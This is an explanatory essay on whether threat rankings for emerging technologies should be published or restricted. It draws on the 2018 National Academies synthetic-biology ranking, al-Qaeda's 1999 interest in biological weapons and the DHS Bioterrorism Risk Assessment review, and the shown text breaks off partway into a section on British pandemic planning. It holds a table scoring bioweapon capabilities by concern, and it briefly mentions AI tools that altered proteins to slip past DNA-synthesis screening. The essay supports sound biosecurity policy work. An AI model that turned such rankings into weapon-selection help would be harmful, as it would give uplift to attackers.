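# Publishing or restricting threat rankings for emerging technologies

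## What a threat ranking contains and who makes one

A threat ranking is a list of possible harmful uses of a technology, ordered or scored by how much concern each deserves. Governments commission them, research institutes write them, and AI companies produce something close to one when they test whether a model could help a person build a weapon. Emerging technologies have little history of attacks, so nobody can calculate the risk from engineered viruses the way insurers price car theft from past thefts. Rankings rely instead on expert judgement, often that of a committee.

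Once the ranking exists, somebody has to decide who may read it. Publishing it lets outsiders correct its mistakes and lets hospitals, companies and foreign governments prepare from the same list, but it may also show attackers where to look. Biologists, computer-security researchers, emergency planners and AI companies have all faced versions of this decision and have not settled on the same answer.

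The decision matters because officials use rankings to spend money and write rules. In 2018 a committee ranked the threats from synthetic biology, the field that modifies or creates organisms with methods borrowed from engineering, for the US Department of Defense. Axios' *Top threats from weaponized organisms* (2018) quoted one member, Diane DiEuliis, asking how the defence and health departments could "tweak their program to match the threats down the road". She also suggested that the government consider developing and stockpiling a universal flu vaccine, a decision about both research and procurement. The ranking also bore on regulation. The United States restricts access to dangerous pathogens partly through the Federal Select Agent Program's fixed list, and CIDRAP's *New report spotlights top synthetic biology threats* highlighted the committee's advice that such lists will not cover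 what engineers can now make. Other rankings serve other officials. The British government keeps a National Risk Register of emergencies of every kind, and a Global Risk Index scores AI-enabled biological tools, which are specialised models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins.

### Information hazard, attention hazard and uplift

Much of the vocabulary for what can go wrong comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, a ranking that put an unworkable weapon at the top would not be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, although it would mislead defenders badly. It might even waste an attacker's time.

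Bostrom divided the category further. *Types of information hazards*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists his definitions, and three of them matter for rankings. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an idea or data that may already be public. Someone who reads in an official document that experts worry most about a certain kind of attack gets no technical help, but may learn which public papers to read first.

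Uplift is the extra ability an attacker gains from a source, compared with what they could do without it. The comparison is hard because attackers start with different abilities. The same page can give nothing to one of two readers, a trained virologist and a teenager with a search engine, and a good deal to the other. Uplift can come from a technology or from a document about it. A threat ranking addresses questions about the technology, such as whether synthetic biology may give an attacker uplift over older methods. The decision to publish depends on the uplift an attacker would get from the document.

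### The National Academies' 2018 ranking

*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* is one ranking that is publicly available in full. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private nonprofits that advise the US government, produced it with funding from the Department of Defense. Officials and scholars had disagreed about how serious the threat from synthetic biology was. In 2016 the director of national intelligence listed genome editing under weapons of mass destruction. A few years earlier, several scholars had argued that synthetic biology had changed little because natural pathogens might be just as effective and easier for an attacker to use.

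The Academies appointed a committee of thirteen people from universities, government laboratories, a state health department and industry. One of them, Patrick Boyle, worked for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The Academies disclosed this as a conflict of interest and said they could find nobody with equivalent expertise who didn't have one. Makers of threat rankings will often meet this problem, because the people who know what a new technology can do tend to be the people selling it. The committee worked from about January 2017 to February 2018. It published its method in an interim report and invited comments through an online survey before it ranked anything. Fifteen outside reviewers then read the draft of the final report.

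The interim report proposed assessing technologies, but the final report assesses capabilities, meaning things an attacker could do. The reasoning was that a technology poses no harm in itself and that an attacker would usually have to combine several. Sarah Denton, in *NASEM Report*, an account of the public briefing, considered this shift perhaps the most influential thing about the study.

The committee judged each capability on four factors. *Usability of the technology* covers how easy the tools are to use, how fast they are developing, what still blocks them and whether other technologies amplify them. *Usability as a weapon* covers how feasible it would be to turn the capability into a working weapon. *Requirements of actors* covers the expertise, resources and size of organisation an attacker would need. *Potential for mitigation* covers defenders' ability to deter or prevent an attack,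 recognise one, trace it to those responsible and manage the consequences.

The members deliberately kept the scoring rough. For each factor, they placed one capability on a scale from low to high, then placed the next relative to it, and so on. They divided the scale into five bands without numbering the bands or weighting the factors. Then they considered everything together and agreed on an overall order in five levels. The table below combines the National Academies' overall levels with their factor scores. Every score is a level of concern, so "High" under mitigation means that defenders would struggle, and "Low" under actors means that the attack would require a lot from the attacker.

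| Overall concern | Capability | Technology | Weapon | Actors | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Re-creating known pathogenic viruses | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium-low |
| Highest | Making existing bacteria more dangerous | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Highest | Making biochemicals inside the body (in situ synthesis) | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | High |
| Moderate to high | Making chemicals through natural metabolic pathways | High | High | Medium | Medium-high |
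| Moderate to high | Making existing viruses more dangerous | Medium-low | Medium-high | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Making chemicals through novel metabolic pathways | Medium-low | High | Medium-low | Medium-high |
| Moderate | Modifying the human microbiome | Medium-low | Medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Moderate | Modifying the human immune system | Medium | Medium-low | Low | High |
| Moderate | Modifying the human genome | Medium-low | Low | Medium-low | High |
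| Lower | Re-creating known pathogenic bacteria | Low | Medium | Low | Medium-low |
| Lower | Creating new pathogens | Low | Medium-high | Low | Medium-high |
| Minimal | Modifying the human genome with gene drives | Low | not scored | not scored | not scored |

Re-creating viruses and making bacteria more dangerous reached the top level because the technology is usable now. In situ synthesis, in which microbes living in or on a person would produce a harmful substance, also reached the top level because its novelty would strain the available defences. According to Denton, Boyle said at the briefing that this result had surprised him most. Gene drives, which push a genetic change through a population by inheritance, came last because an attacker would have to wait for generations of human reproduction.

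Making chemicals through natural pathways scores at least as high as re-creating viruses on every factor, and higher on two, yet the committee ranked it one level lower. The same is true when it is compared with making bacteria more dangerous. The committee explained that the final order can't be calculated from the factor scores because members also used other information in their overall judgement. For this capability, it pointed to the skill needed for efficient production. That may be right, but the requirements-of-actors factor is partly meant to measure expertise, and all three capabilities tie on it. Readers can raise this objection only because the committee published its factor scores and reasons along with the order.

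The overall levels also hide differences between threats. Re-creating known bacteria and creating new pathogens have the same overall level, and both are technically very hard. But many known bacteria can be treated with antibiotics or other drugs, while a wholly new pathogen would be much harder to defend against.

The ranking is narrower than its title suggests. The committee used no classified information and knew nothing about the intentions or abilities of particular groups. It therefore refused to call its work a threat assessment, reserving "threat" for capability combined with intent. It also avoided "risk", which it took to mean likelihood combined with severity, and used "concern" instead. The committee judged what is feasible and how well defenders could cope, but did not estimate how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. The levels are relative because the committee did not compare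 its twelve capabilities with natural pandemics or nuclear weapons. A place in the top level means only that members were more concerned about that capability than about those in lower levels.

The ranking also does not measure uplift. An attacker who wants a known virus might rebuild it from its published sequence or steal a sample from a laboratory. The committee scored only the rebuilding, because without information about actual attackers it could not say which route they would prefer. Sceptics who thought natural pathogens were the easier route could therefore accept every score and still disagree about how much synthetic biology had changed.

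The committee did not mean the order to last. Boyle told The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, that it was "just a snapshot of current capabilities" and that he expected the method to last longer. The committee's chair, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, said in the National Academies' press release, *If Misused, Synthetic Biology Could Expand the Possibility of Creating New Weapons* (2018), that nobody can predict when the enabling advances will come, because they depend on commercial work, academic research and fields outside biology. To keep the order useful for longer, the committee added a table of the obstacles that held each capability back and the developments that would remove them. It shaded the developments that commercial demand was likely to speed up. The order is now more than eight years old and does not necessarily describe capabilities in 2026.

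Readers can misuse even a fresh ranking. Pamela Silver, a Harvard biologist who had reviewed the draft, worried in KQED's *Report for Defense Department Ranks Top Threats From Synthetic Biology* that people would take away the top three entries "and then ignore the others". The same story described an exercise run a month earlier by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in which a fictional terrorist group combined parts of two viruses into a new one and 150 million people died within a year. The committee had put the creation of new pathogens near the bottom of its ranking. It was judging how hard they would be to create, while the exercise was about what would follow if someone succeeded. An official who saw only the order of the ranking could easily miss that the two don't really contradict each other.

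### The parts of a ranking

The 2018 report shows that a ranking combines several kinds of information. These can include a method, a list of items, a scored order, the reasons and scenarios behind the scores, a description of gaps in defences, and the names of specific products. Few documents contain all of these in full. Each kind gives defenders and attackers something different.

The method is probably the easiest part to release. Defenders can use it to rescore the list when the technology changes or apply the same factors to new capabilities, and the committee included a set of questions in an appendix to help them. An attacker learns nothing from reading that a cheap, simple and untraceable weapon deserves more concern than an expensive and conspicuous one.

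Items are less simple, because some may be new to readers. The committee gathered possibilities that people had already mentioned in various venues, then added new ones. An idea already in circulation carries an attention hazard at most, but a new one also carries an idea hazard, and nobody can take it back once it is published. The list also helps defenders see what is missing. For instance, the 2018 study left out attacks on crops and livestock, which an agriculture department needs to know.

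A defence ministry can use the order and scores to decide what to fund next, but they also give an attacker a free shortlist compiled by experts. Because the committee worked without intelligence on attackers, its ranking reflects feasibility rather than likelihood. That is closer to what an attacker wants to know, which is what would work. A ranking by likelihood would mostly reveal what governments believe other attackers intend. Using only five broad levels makes the ranking much less precise, and a low place on it might even discourage an attacker. Still, leaving secrets out of a ranking does not by itself make it harmless.

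Outsiders need to see the reasons behind a ranking to correct its errors, as the puzzle about chemicals showed, but the reasons are also the part most likely to give attackers technical help inadvertently. If a ranking states that some obstacle blocks a capability, defenders can monitor that obstacle, but attackers can also work on overcoming it. How much the statement helps an attacker depends on the detail. The National Academies described one barrier as "limited understanding of microbiome", which points to no solution. A paragraph on which experiments had come closest to overcoming that barrier would help an attacker more, and at some point such detail turns an attention hazard into a data hazard. The committee said that it had kept its descriptions of misuse "neither comprehensive nor enabling". Scenarios need the same care, because a vivid one has to connect the steps of an attack to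 be persuasive.

Defenders and attackers both want to know where the gaps in defences are. A hospital that learns which attack its tests would miss can buy better tests if it has the money and time, but an attacker needs neither to choose that attack. The 2018 committee described gaps only in general terms. It did not comprehensively assess the government's ability to respond, and it called what it found "potential vulnerabilities". Its mitigation scores still show roughly where defences are weak.

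A threat ranking rarely names specific products when it covers broad capabilities, but it has to when it covers tools. An index of AI-enabled biological tools that left out the models' names would be of little use to the developers who ought to add safeguards, or to a funder deciding which developers to pressure. Including the names could also save an attacker the work of finding out which model to download.

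### Publication, partial release and secrecy

Because the parts of a ranking differ, the agency that commissioned it can publish the whole document, restrict it to itself and a few cleared readers, or release only part of it. Partial release can mean redaction (removing passages before the document reaches a wider audience) or tiered release (giving different audiences different amounts of the same document). For example, an agency could publish its method and its list of items but send the account of gaps only to the people able to close them.

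The National Academies decided before the work began to keep classified material out of the deliberations, so they could publish the full report without clearance. They said this also allowed a wider community to take part. As a result, however, the report does not estimate likelihood. The committee suggested that the Department of Defense could add this estimate later by combining the public assessment with intelligence on actual groups. The resulting ranking would presumably be secret, so a government can end up with an open ranking and a closed one that share a method and most of their items.

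Deciding whether to release a ranking is also separate from deciding whether to release the technical findings behind it. When the committee put the re-creation of viruses in its top level, scientists had already rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, and the genomes of known human viruses were publicly available in databases such as GenBank, as Axios reported. Withholding the ranking would not have removed any of that information, and publishing it added no laboratory instructions. A government could also announce that a certain capability worries it most while withholding the experiment that changed its assessment. A reviewer who clears a laboratory paper has looked mainly for data hazards. A ranking that cites the paper can carry an attention hazard even if it contains no such data, so it needs its own review.

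## Estimating what publication gives attackers

Because uplift depends on the reader, a reviewer who wants to estimate what a published ranking would give attackers has to picture particular ones, such as a state weapons programme, a terrorist group or a lone graduate student with a grudge. Four questions help, in this order:

1. Who might read the ranking and want to use it?
2. What do those readers already know?
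3. Would the ranking change which weapon they choose?
4. Would it change their chance of succeeding with that weapon?

This order saves work because the reviewer can move on if everyone able to act on an entry has known about it for years. Publishing the entry wouldn't change what they choose to do or how likely they are to succeed.

The Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the research organisation RAND, asks its researchers similar questions. Under its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), they describe who could exploit a finding, how novel and accessible the information is, and how likely misuse would be. They also state whether their project might reveal a new type of hazard, create a new instance of a known type or amplify an existing hazard. A threat ranking is most likely to amplify existing hazards.

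Asking separately how a ranking affects an attacker's choice of weapon and chances of success distinguishes two kinds of help. A reader may learn from the ranking which weapon is worth looking into, and may also learn how to get past an obstacle to making or using it. Most of the National Academies' 2018 ranking could provide only the first kind.

Pointing attackers to a threat does harm only if they would otherwise have chosen something else and the new choice is worse for the victims. A group may kill fewer people if it pursues a germ weapon it can't make instead of a truck bomb it could have built. But a publisher can hardly rely on that, because the occasional group that succeeded with the germ weapon might kill far more people than the bomb would have.

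The number of plausible attackers matters as well as their skill. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that if the only plausible attackers are a few highly capable ones, defenders can share easily discovered information widely, because those attackers already have it or will soon find it. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy insight may be worth holding back, since many of them would never reach it alone. The most worrying reader of a ranking is probably between these extremes, capable enough to act on an idea but not informed enough to have had it already.

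Attackers also want different things. Several participants at a workshop on computer-based biology noted that some attackers would prefer cheap disruption to the greatest possible destruction (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). It is hard to tell which kind of attacker a group is, as two accounts of al-Qaeda show. In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had led the CIA's task force on al-Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction, found no evidence that its leaders thought crude poisons suitable for attacking the United States. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had called off an attack on the New York subway for "something better". *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) describes a group that favours cheap and technically undemanding options, including crude toxins. The group Mowatt-Larssen describes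 would look for the most destructive weapon on a ranking, while the group Harmouch describes would look first at the scores for what an attack requires.

### Al-Zawahiri's message of April 1999

The best-known case of pointing also comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of the group's military committee, about a book on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent warnings about how simple they were to make from easily available materials. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

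The message became public by luck. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul for $1,100 in late 2001. ArtsJournal (2004), summarising Cullison's own account in The Atlantic, reported that someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November, the night before the city fell to the Northern Alliance. Al-Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop, which held nearly a thousand text documents. Pita and Gunaratna say that the seller named Atef's office, not the central office, as the source of the computers. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the Journal said that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic. Although the files passed through a looter, the message is still unusually good evidence of motive, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no reason to frighten Western readers.

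By al-Zawahiri's account, public alarm turned al-Qaeda towards one class of weapon, which is what the term "attention hazard" describes. But the alarm did not create the group's intent to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Bin Laden had already called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s.

Even this has another possible explanation. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Both accounts could be true. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

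Cohen's demonstration was quite different from a threat ranking. It was vivid and reached anyone with a television, and a bag of sugar doesn't show how hard it is to produce and spread spores. The claim that caught al-Zawahiri's attention, that the weapons were simple to make, turned out to be wrong for al-Qaeda. A ranking that scored the difficulty accurately might have discouraged him.

The book he was reading is a closer comparison. Al-Zawahiri wrote that it had led him to further references, including articles in Science and The New England Journal of Medicine, and he suggested that Atef find someone who could obtain them. A published ranking usually has a bibliography too, which reviewers could easily overlook if they check only the text for dangerous detail.

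### What became of the programme

Al-Zawahiri and Atef started work the next month under the code name Yogurt, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. For scale, al-Zawahiri once demanded that a subordinate explain a $756 phone bill, in a memo reproduced in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004).

Al-Zawahiri planned to hire a specialist. Pita and Gunaratna, who interviewed intelligence officers involved in the arrests, describe his dealings with Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani research council. Ahmed wrote from Europe in 1999 that he had visited a high-containment laboratory, and he complained about money. In a second letter he admitted that he had obtained neither a disease-causing strain of anthrax nor the vaccines. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000.

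Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, took over the programme and worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He then tried to restart the work through a contact at an Indonesian institute, who refused to help. Malaysian police arrested him that December. More money alone might not have made the programme succeed. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, but the anthrax its members sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood from a rooftop in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain.

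Other specialists think al-Qaeda got further. Harmouch writes that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. The Deccan Herald reported that Mowatt-Larssen also believed the group had secured a laboratory and deadly strains. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first thought. Rauf's letters are strong evidence that he failed, but they contain nothing about Sufaat, who came later. Pita and Gunaratna themselves point out that anthrax is endemic in Afghan cattle and that a microbiologist might have isolated a dangerous strain from a sick animal.

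The disagreement matters for publishers. If the programme failed because its members lacked the necessary skills, al-Qaeda's interest did little harm. If soldiers stopped it after two and a half years, the outcome is much weaker evidence that attracting such a group's attention is safe. On either account, public warnings did not teach al-Qaeda to make anthrax, since the group depended on recruited scientists for that.

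People who retell the case sometimes miss this distinction. The RAND framework dates the programme to 2001 and describes al-Zawahiri as replicating methods from scientific journals, after which al-Qaeda began culturing anthrax. In the message that Pita and Gunaratna quote, the journal articles are items on a reading list, and he hadn't yet obtained them. A reviewer who relied on RAND's version would mistake a case of pointing for one of teaching and overestimate how much open literature helped the group.

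The message shows that public concern can attract a capable group's attention, but one message isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. Nobody knows how many other groups heard the same warnings and ignored them, or how many took an interest and never had their computers stolen. Researchers have measured how attackers respond when someone publishes a software flaw, but biological attacks are too rare for similar counts.

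### How cautious specialists think publishers should be

Biosecurity specialists have drawn opposite lessons from this thin evidence. Eleven of them gave their views in *Anonymous answers*, which the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours compiled from interviews with policymakers, grantmakers and researchers. The charity picked people it considered trustworthy and established, so the answers show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

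Several people thought the field was too secretive. One was rarely impressed by the secrets colleagues shared, and suspected that the field's ideas about how attacks would happen contained severe mistakes that outsiders couldn't correct because they weren't allowed to see them. Another argued that "science fiction stories are way more inspiring than the reality" of weapons development. The idea that someone in a garage could kill a billion people in two months would thrill a person who wants to do it, but an honest account of the years of expensive work and the good chance of arrest would not. Al-Qaeda's history fits this argument rather well, since what al-Zawahiri remembered was talk of how easy the weapons were.

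Others wanted more restraint. One complained about colleagues who find a scary paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. Another would disclose threats publicly only when there was no other way to reach the intended audience, and recalled that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely kept secret. That comparison fits a new idea better than it fits most entries in a ranking, because attackers today don't need an official report to learn, for example, that biological weapons are possible.

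The two camps are closer than they sound, because hardly anyone in the collection wants to publish instructions for an attack. They mostly disagree about whether to identify the most dangerous technologies publicly. One specialist, who admitted to having no disciplined method for handling hazardous information, may have come nearest to explaining why they disagree. The specialist said that much of the concern is overblown if bad actors are rare or don't try very hard, but that there were no good numbers to settle the question.

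Better evidence may come slowly. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience told the National Academies' workshop about a study in which AI tools altered proteins enough to get past some screening systems. Reviewers disagreed widely about how much of it was safe to publish, and nobody could responsibly settle the disagreement by making the proteins to test whether they worked as weapons.

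Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty of this kind should usually make people more careful, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is therefore very valuable. For rankings, the first point favors restriction, but the second is a reason to publish, since outside criticism of a published ranking is one way to get that information.

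### The argument that it is already public

People who favour publication often argue that a ranking contains nothing an attacker couldn't find elsewhere. One of the 80,000 Hours specialists argued that an adversary able to exploit advanced biotechnology is probably smart enough to read the scientific literature, and that one without that ability will struggle to use the idea.

The argument leaves out the work of choosing among possible attacks. Bostrom observes that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the most promising. The better defenders are at focusing on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly warn that both states and smaller groups may struggle to come up with ideas on their own. Al-Zawahiri is a fair test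 of the dilemma. He was educated and led a group that wanted such weapons, yet he said he had overlooked them, which counts against the first half of the dilemma. His programme's failure to produce a weapon gives some support to the second half.

A ranking of twelve broad capabilities, most of them familiar from the news, might save an attacker only an afternoon of searching, far less than a list of named products would.

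Lewis and colleagues give a reason to doubt the broader version of the argument, that one more document can't make things worse because so many pathogen genomes and laboratory methods are already public. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and argue that a single piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, which implies that it becomes more hazardous as the others are found. If everything an attacker needs is public except the knowledge of which parts to combine, a ranking that supplies that knowledge is more useful to the attacker than it would have been when the methods were secret.

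#### States and official lists

The argument that attackers already know what a ranking would tell them is usually a good one for states, since a government with its own weapons scientists can judge for itself what is feasible. But it may find it harder to work out what its rivals fear. Lewis and colleagues give the example of Japan. When the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. A ranking's mitigation scores could therefore interest a state more than its list of threats.

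Much of what smaller groups can find is rubbish. Secrecy News (2005) described *The Mujahideen Poisons Handbook*, which included a recipe for "betaluminium poison". No such poison exists, and the name appears to be a garbled form of botulinum. The chemist George Smith found the handbook "crammed with errors" and at first took it for a hoax. Pita and Gunaratna say that jihadist manuals online barely cover biological agents.

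Advocates of openness can fairly cite the handbook as proof that public information isn't the same as usable knowledge. But it also shows how an official ranking differs from scattered speculation, because a reader who can't tell a real toxin from a spelling mistake has a lot to gain from a list that experts have checked. An official ranking's credibility can also discourage would-be attackers, who had good reason to believe the 2018 committee when it ranked the creation of new pathogens low.

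#### Secrecy that draws attention

Withholding a ranking can also draw attackers' attention to the threats it lists. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that a public row over whether to release information advertises it.

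A withheld hazard may turn out to be smaller than it looked. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They therefore kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. Other laboratories later received the bacteria and found that an existing antitoxin worked. In the meantime, anyone following the story had learned that experts considered the toxin too dangerous to describe, and fewer scientists had been able to check the claim.

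A secret ranking gives attackers no signal if the agency never announces it and it doesn't leak. But officials do send a signal when they announce a ranking and then withdraw it, or publish it with the top entry redacted. An agency that is going to restrict all or part of a ranking therefore does better to decide this before announcing it.

#### Threats that nobody can build yet

Attackers sometimes can't use an idea, however well known it is. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned publicly about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Some of them wrote in Think Global Health that they had given the warning while the ability to make such an organism was still at least a decade away. For now the warning gives attackers very little, and researchers who had been working towards the technology can still change course.

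But such a warning can't be taken back, and the scientists thought mirror bacteria might become possible within 10 to 30 years. Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by how the technology is likely to develop as well as by its current state. An entry that looks safe to publish because nobody can act on it yet may become dangerous later.

### When AI models do the searching

Much of the information that counts as "already public" is hard to find. Some participants at the National Academies' 2025 workshop said that information that once seemed low-risk because it was obscure becomes easy to discover and combine when AI systems can gather scattered content. A few added that risk accumulates across publications, so if one study shows how to get from A to B and a new one shows how to get from B to C, reviewers should ask whether getting from A to C would be dangerous. The same test would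 suit a ranking's bibliography, because the committee has already collected the relevant papers there.

The participants gave opinions about computational research and did not measure what attackers gain from rankings. Models could make published rankings either more or less useful to attackers. If a model can assemble a shortlist of threats on request, a published shortlist saves an attacker less work. But attackers who start from a trusted entry can ask a model to find and explain the papers behind it, so a ranking that only names threats may lead them more quickly to papers they can learn from.

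Harmouch goes further and warns that large language models can generate step-by-step instructions for producing biological agents. But al-Qaeda lacked more than instructions in 1999. Rauf couldn't get a disease-causing strain, and a better explanation of the literature would not have given him one. Some of the other obstacles have shrunk since then. Harmouch points to cheap gene-editing kits and to DNA-synthesis companies that screen orders inconsistently, and some workshop participants thought the expertise needed to use biological software was gradually declining. A reviewer in 2026 therefore can't assume that the same obstacles would stop a group with Yogurt's budget.

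## Estimating what publication gives defenders and the public

The benefit of publishing a ranking is whatever defenders and the public gain beyond what they would get if it were restricted. The officials who commissioned the ranking will read it either way, and they can show it to outside experts with security clearances, so it can be useful even if publishing it adds nothing.

Publishing a threat ranking might let outsiders correct its errors, let voters and legislators hold officials to account for how they assess a threat, and let countries and companies that don't share secrets prepare from the same list. Each of these benefits occurred, or was supposed to occur, in a well-documented case that we can use to test whether publication made the difference.

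### Correction: the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

One of the most thorough corrections of a threat ranking was made to one that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had classified SECRET, its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. In April 2004 a presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide federal spending on research and preparedness. DHS hired Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, and completed the first assessment in 2006. It ranked 27 natural pathogens and an engineered strain of anthrax resistant to several drugs.

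DHS commissioned the National Academies to review the assessment, according to its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*. The National Research Council, then the Academies' research arm, appointed a committee and published its findings as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). DHS declassified parts of the assessment so that the committee could discuss them publicly.

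One chapter, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, explains how the ranking worked. Battelle broke an attack into 17 stages, such as choosing a target, choosing an agent, producing it and transporting it. Experts estimated the probability of each possible outcome at each stage. Multiplying the probabilities along one sequence of outcomes gave the probability of that scenario, and multiplying the result by the expected deaths gave the scenario's contribution to the risk. The sum over all of an agent's scenarios determined its rank.

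DHS had borrowed this method from nuclear safety. The committee's main objection was that terrorists, unlike reactor parts, can watch what defenders do, adapt, and wait for the worst moment to attack. The committee pointed out that if scientists discovered that an agent was far more effective than anyone had thought, the model's estimate of the probability that terrorists would choose it would not change.

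In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) illustrate the point with the September 11 attacks. They argue that experts would have given al-Qaeda a small probability of choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability of using planes, and that multiplying these by the deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is a little unfair, since multiplying small probabilities is correct if the probabilities are right, but experts had no good way to estimate them.

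The committee also found mistakes in the mathematics. If terrorists have succeeded once, and each further attempt succeeds with probability λ until the authorities stop one, the expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − λ). DHS had used 1 + λ/(1 + λ)². When λ is 0.9, the right answer is 10, but the DHS formula gives about 1.25. Committee members raised this on a visit to Battelle in October 2006, and later briefing materials contained a new formula, 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which gives 91. The committee picked 0.9 only as an illustration, but the model multiplied the expected number of attacks by the expected deaths, so an error in the number of attacks could matter a great deal.

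Perhaps the strangest fault was that DHS presented the results after dividing every agent's score by an undisclosed constant, chosen so that the average scores added up to 1. Readers could see that one agent scored higher than another but could not recover the expected number of deaths for either. If the country cut the deaths from every agent to a third, none of the reported scores would change. The committee guessed that someone had wanted to make the estimates seem less stark. The scores were classified either way, so withholding the constant hid nothing more from terrorists, but it prevented even readers with clearance from reproducing any of the results.

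#### The dispute and the repairs

The committee made 13 recommendations. It wanted DHS to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries, simplify the calculations and report results without the hidden constant. The committee said nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the deficiencies. Parnell and colleagues also called for a standing panel of independent technical reviewers, and for DHS to involve the public and private organisations that would have to act on the results.

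DHS received a draft in January 2008 to check for secrets, and also disputed the findings. In a technical reply, DHS (2008) admitted one mathematical mistake, which it said had no effect on the results, and attributed the other alleged errors to misunderstandings by the committee. It also said a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking.

DHS had a reasonable case on how to model terrorists. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide. It also objected that the committee's preferred models assume an attacker who knows which choices will cause the most harm, when the US government itself can't always predict this. Al-Qaeda's experience supports this objection, since al-Zawahiri underestimated how hard biological weapons were to make. The committee acknowledged that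 its approach would give a conservative estimate, one that errs towards overstating the danger.

Hiding the constant is much harder to defend. It also weakened DHS's other replies, because DHS can't expect readers to accept its word that an error made no difference when it prevents them from reproducing its results.

The dispute also shows how much a review depends on what the reviewers get to read. The committee's 2007 interim report was far milder, and DHS quoted its description of the method as "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it received the full assessment only after issuing the interim report. DHS replied that it had sent copies to the chair and another key member months earlier. Whoever was right, the committee became much more critical after studying the document itself, so a review based on briefings could easily have missed the worst faults.

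Many of the repairs took years. *Biodefense* (2017), a report by Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes them. DHS issued further full assessments in 2008 and 2010, but its managers then told staff to deal with the criticisms before producing another. The next appeared in May 2017. Officials told GAO that they had acted on 12 of the 13 recommendations. They said they had added models of how adversaries make decisions, estimates of economic damage and tools for considering newly recognised threats, sent biological data to other agencies for review, and put the models and methods on a secure website for people with access. DHS rejected the remaining recommendation, to stop using probability distributions where single probabilities would do. GAO did not check independently whether the changes solved the problems.

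DHS got this correction from outside review without publishing the ranking. A few qualified people with clearances and enough time found faults that the authors had missed. Publication would have brought more readers and, if DHS had disclosed the constant, let anyone repeat the calculation. Scrutiny of a published ranking also doesn't depend on whether the agency invites it. DHS did invite criticism, but a department that expected a bad review might not. How much publication would improve scrutiny of a ranking therefore depends on whether independent experts have already seen it in full.

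Publishing the criticism is a separate choice from publishing the ranking. Because the committee's findings were public, Congress and its auditors could ask DHS nine years later what it had done about them.

### Accountability: Britain's pandemic planning

Even a corrected ranking helps little if officials ignore it. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004. The assessments directly informed two of the 12 response plans GAO identified and provided background for another seven. DHS agreed to write guidance on when its staff should use the assessments, but in 2016 it told GAO that it had put the work on hold indefinitely.

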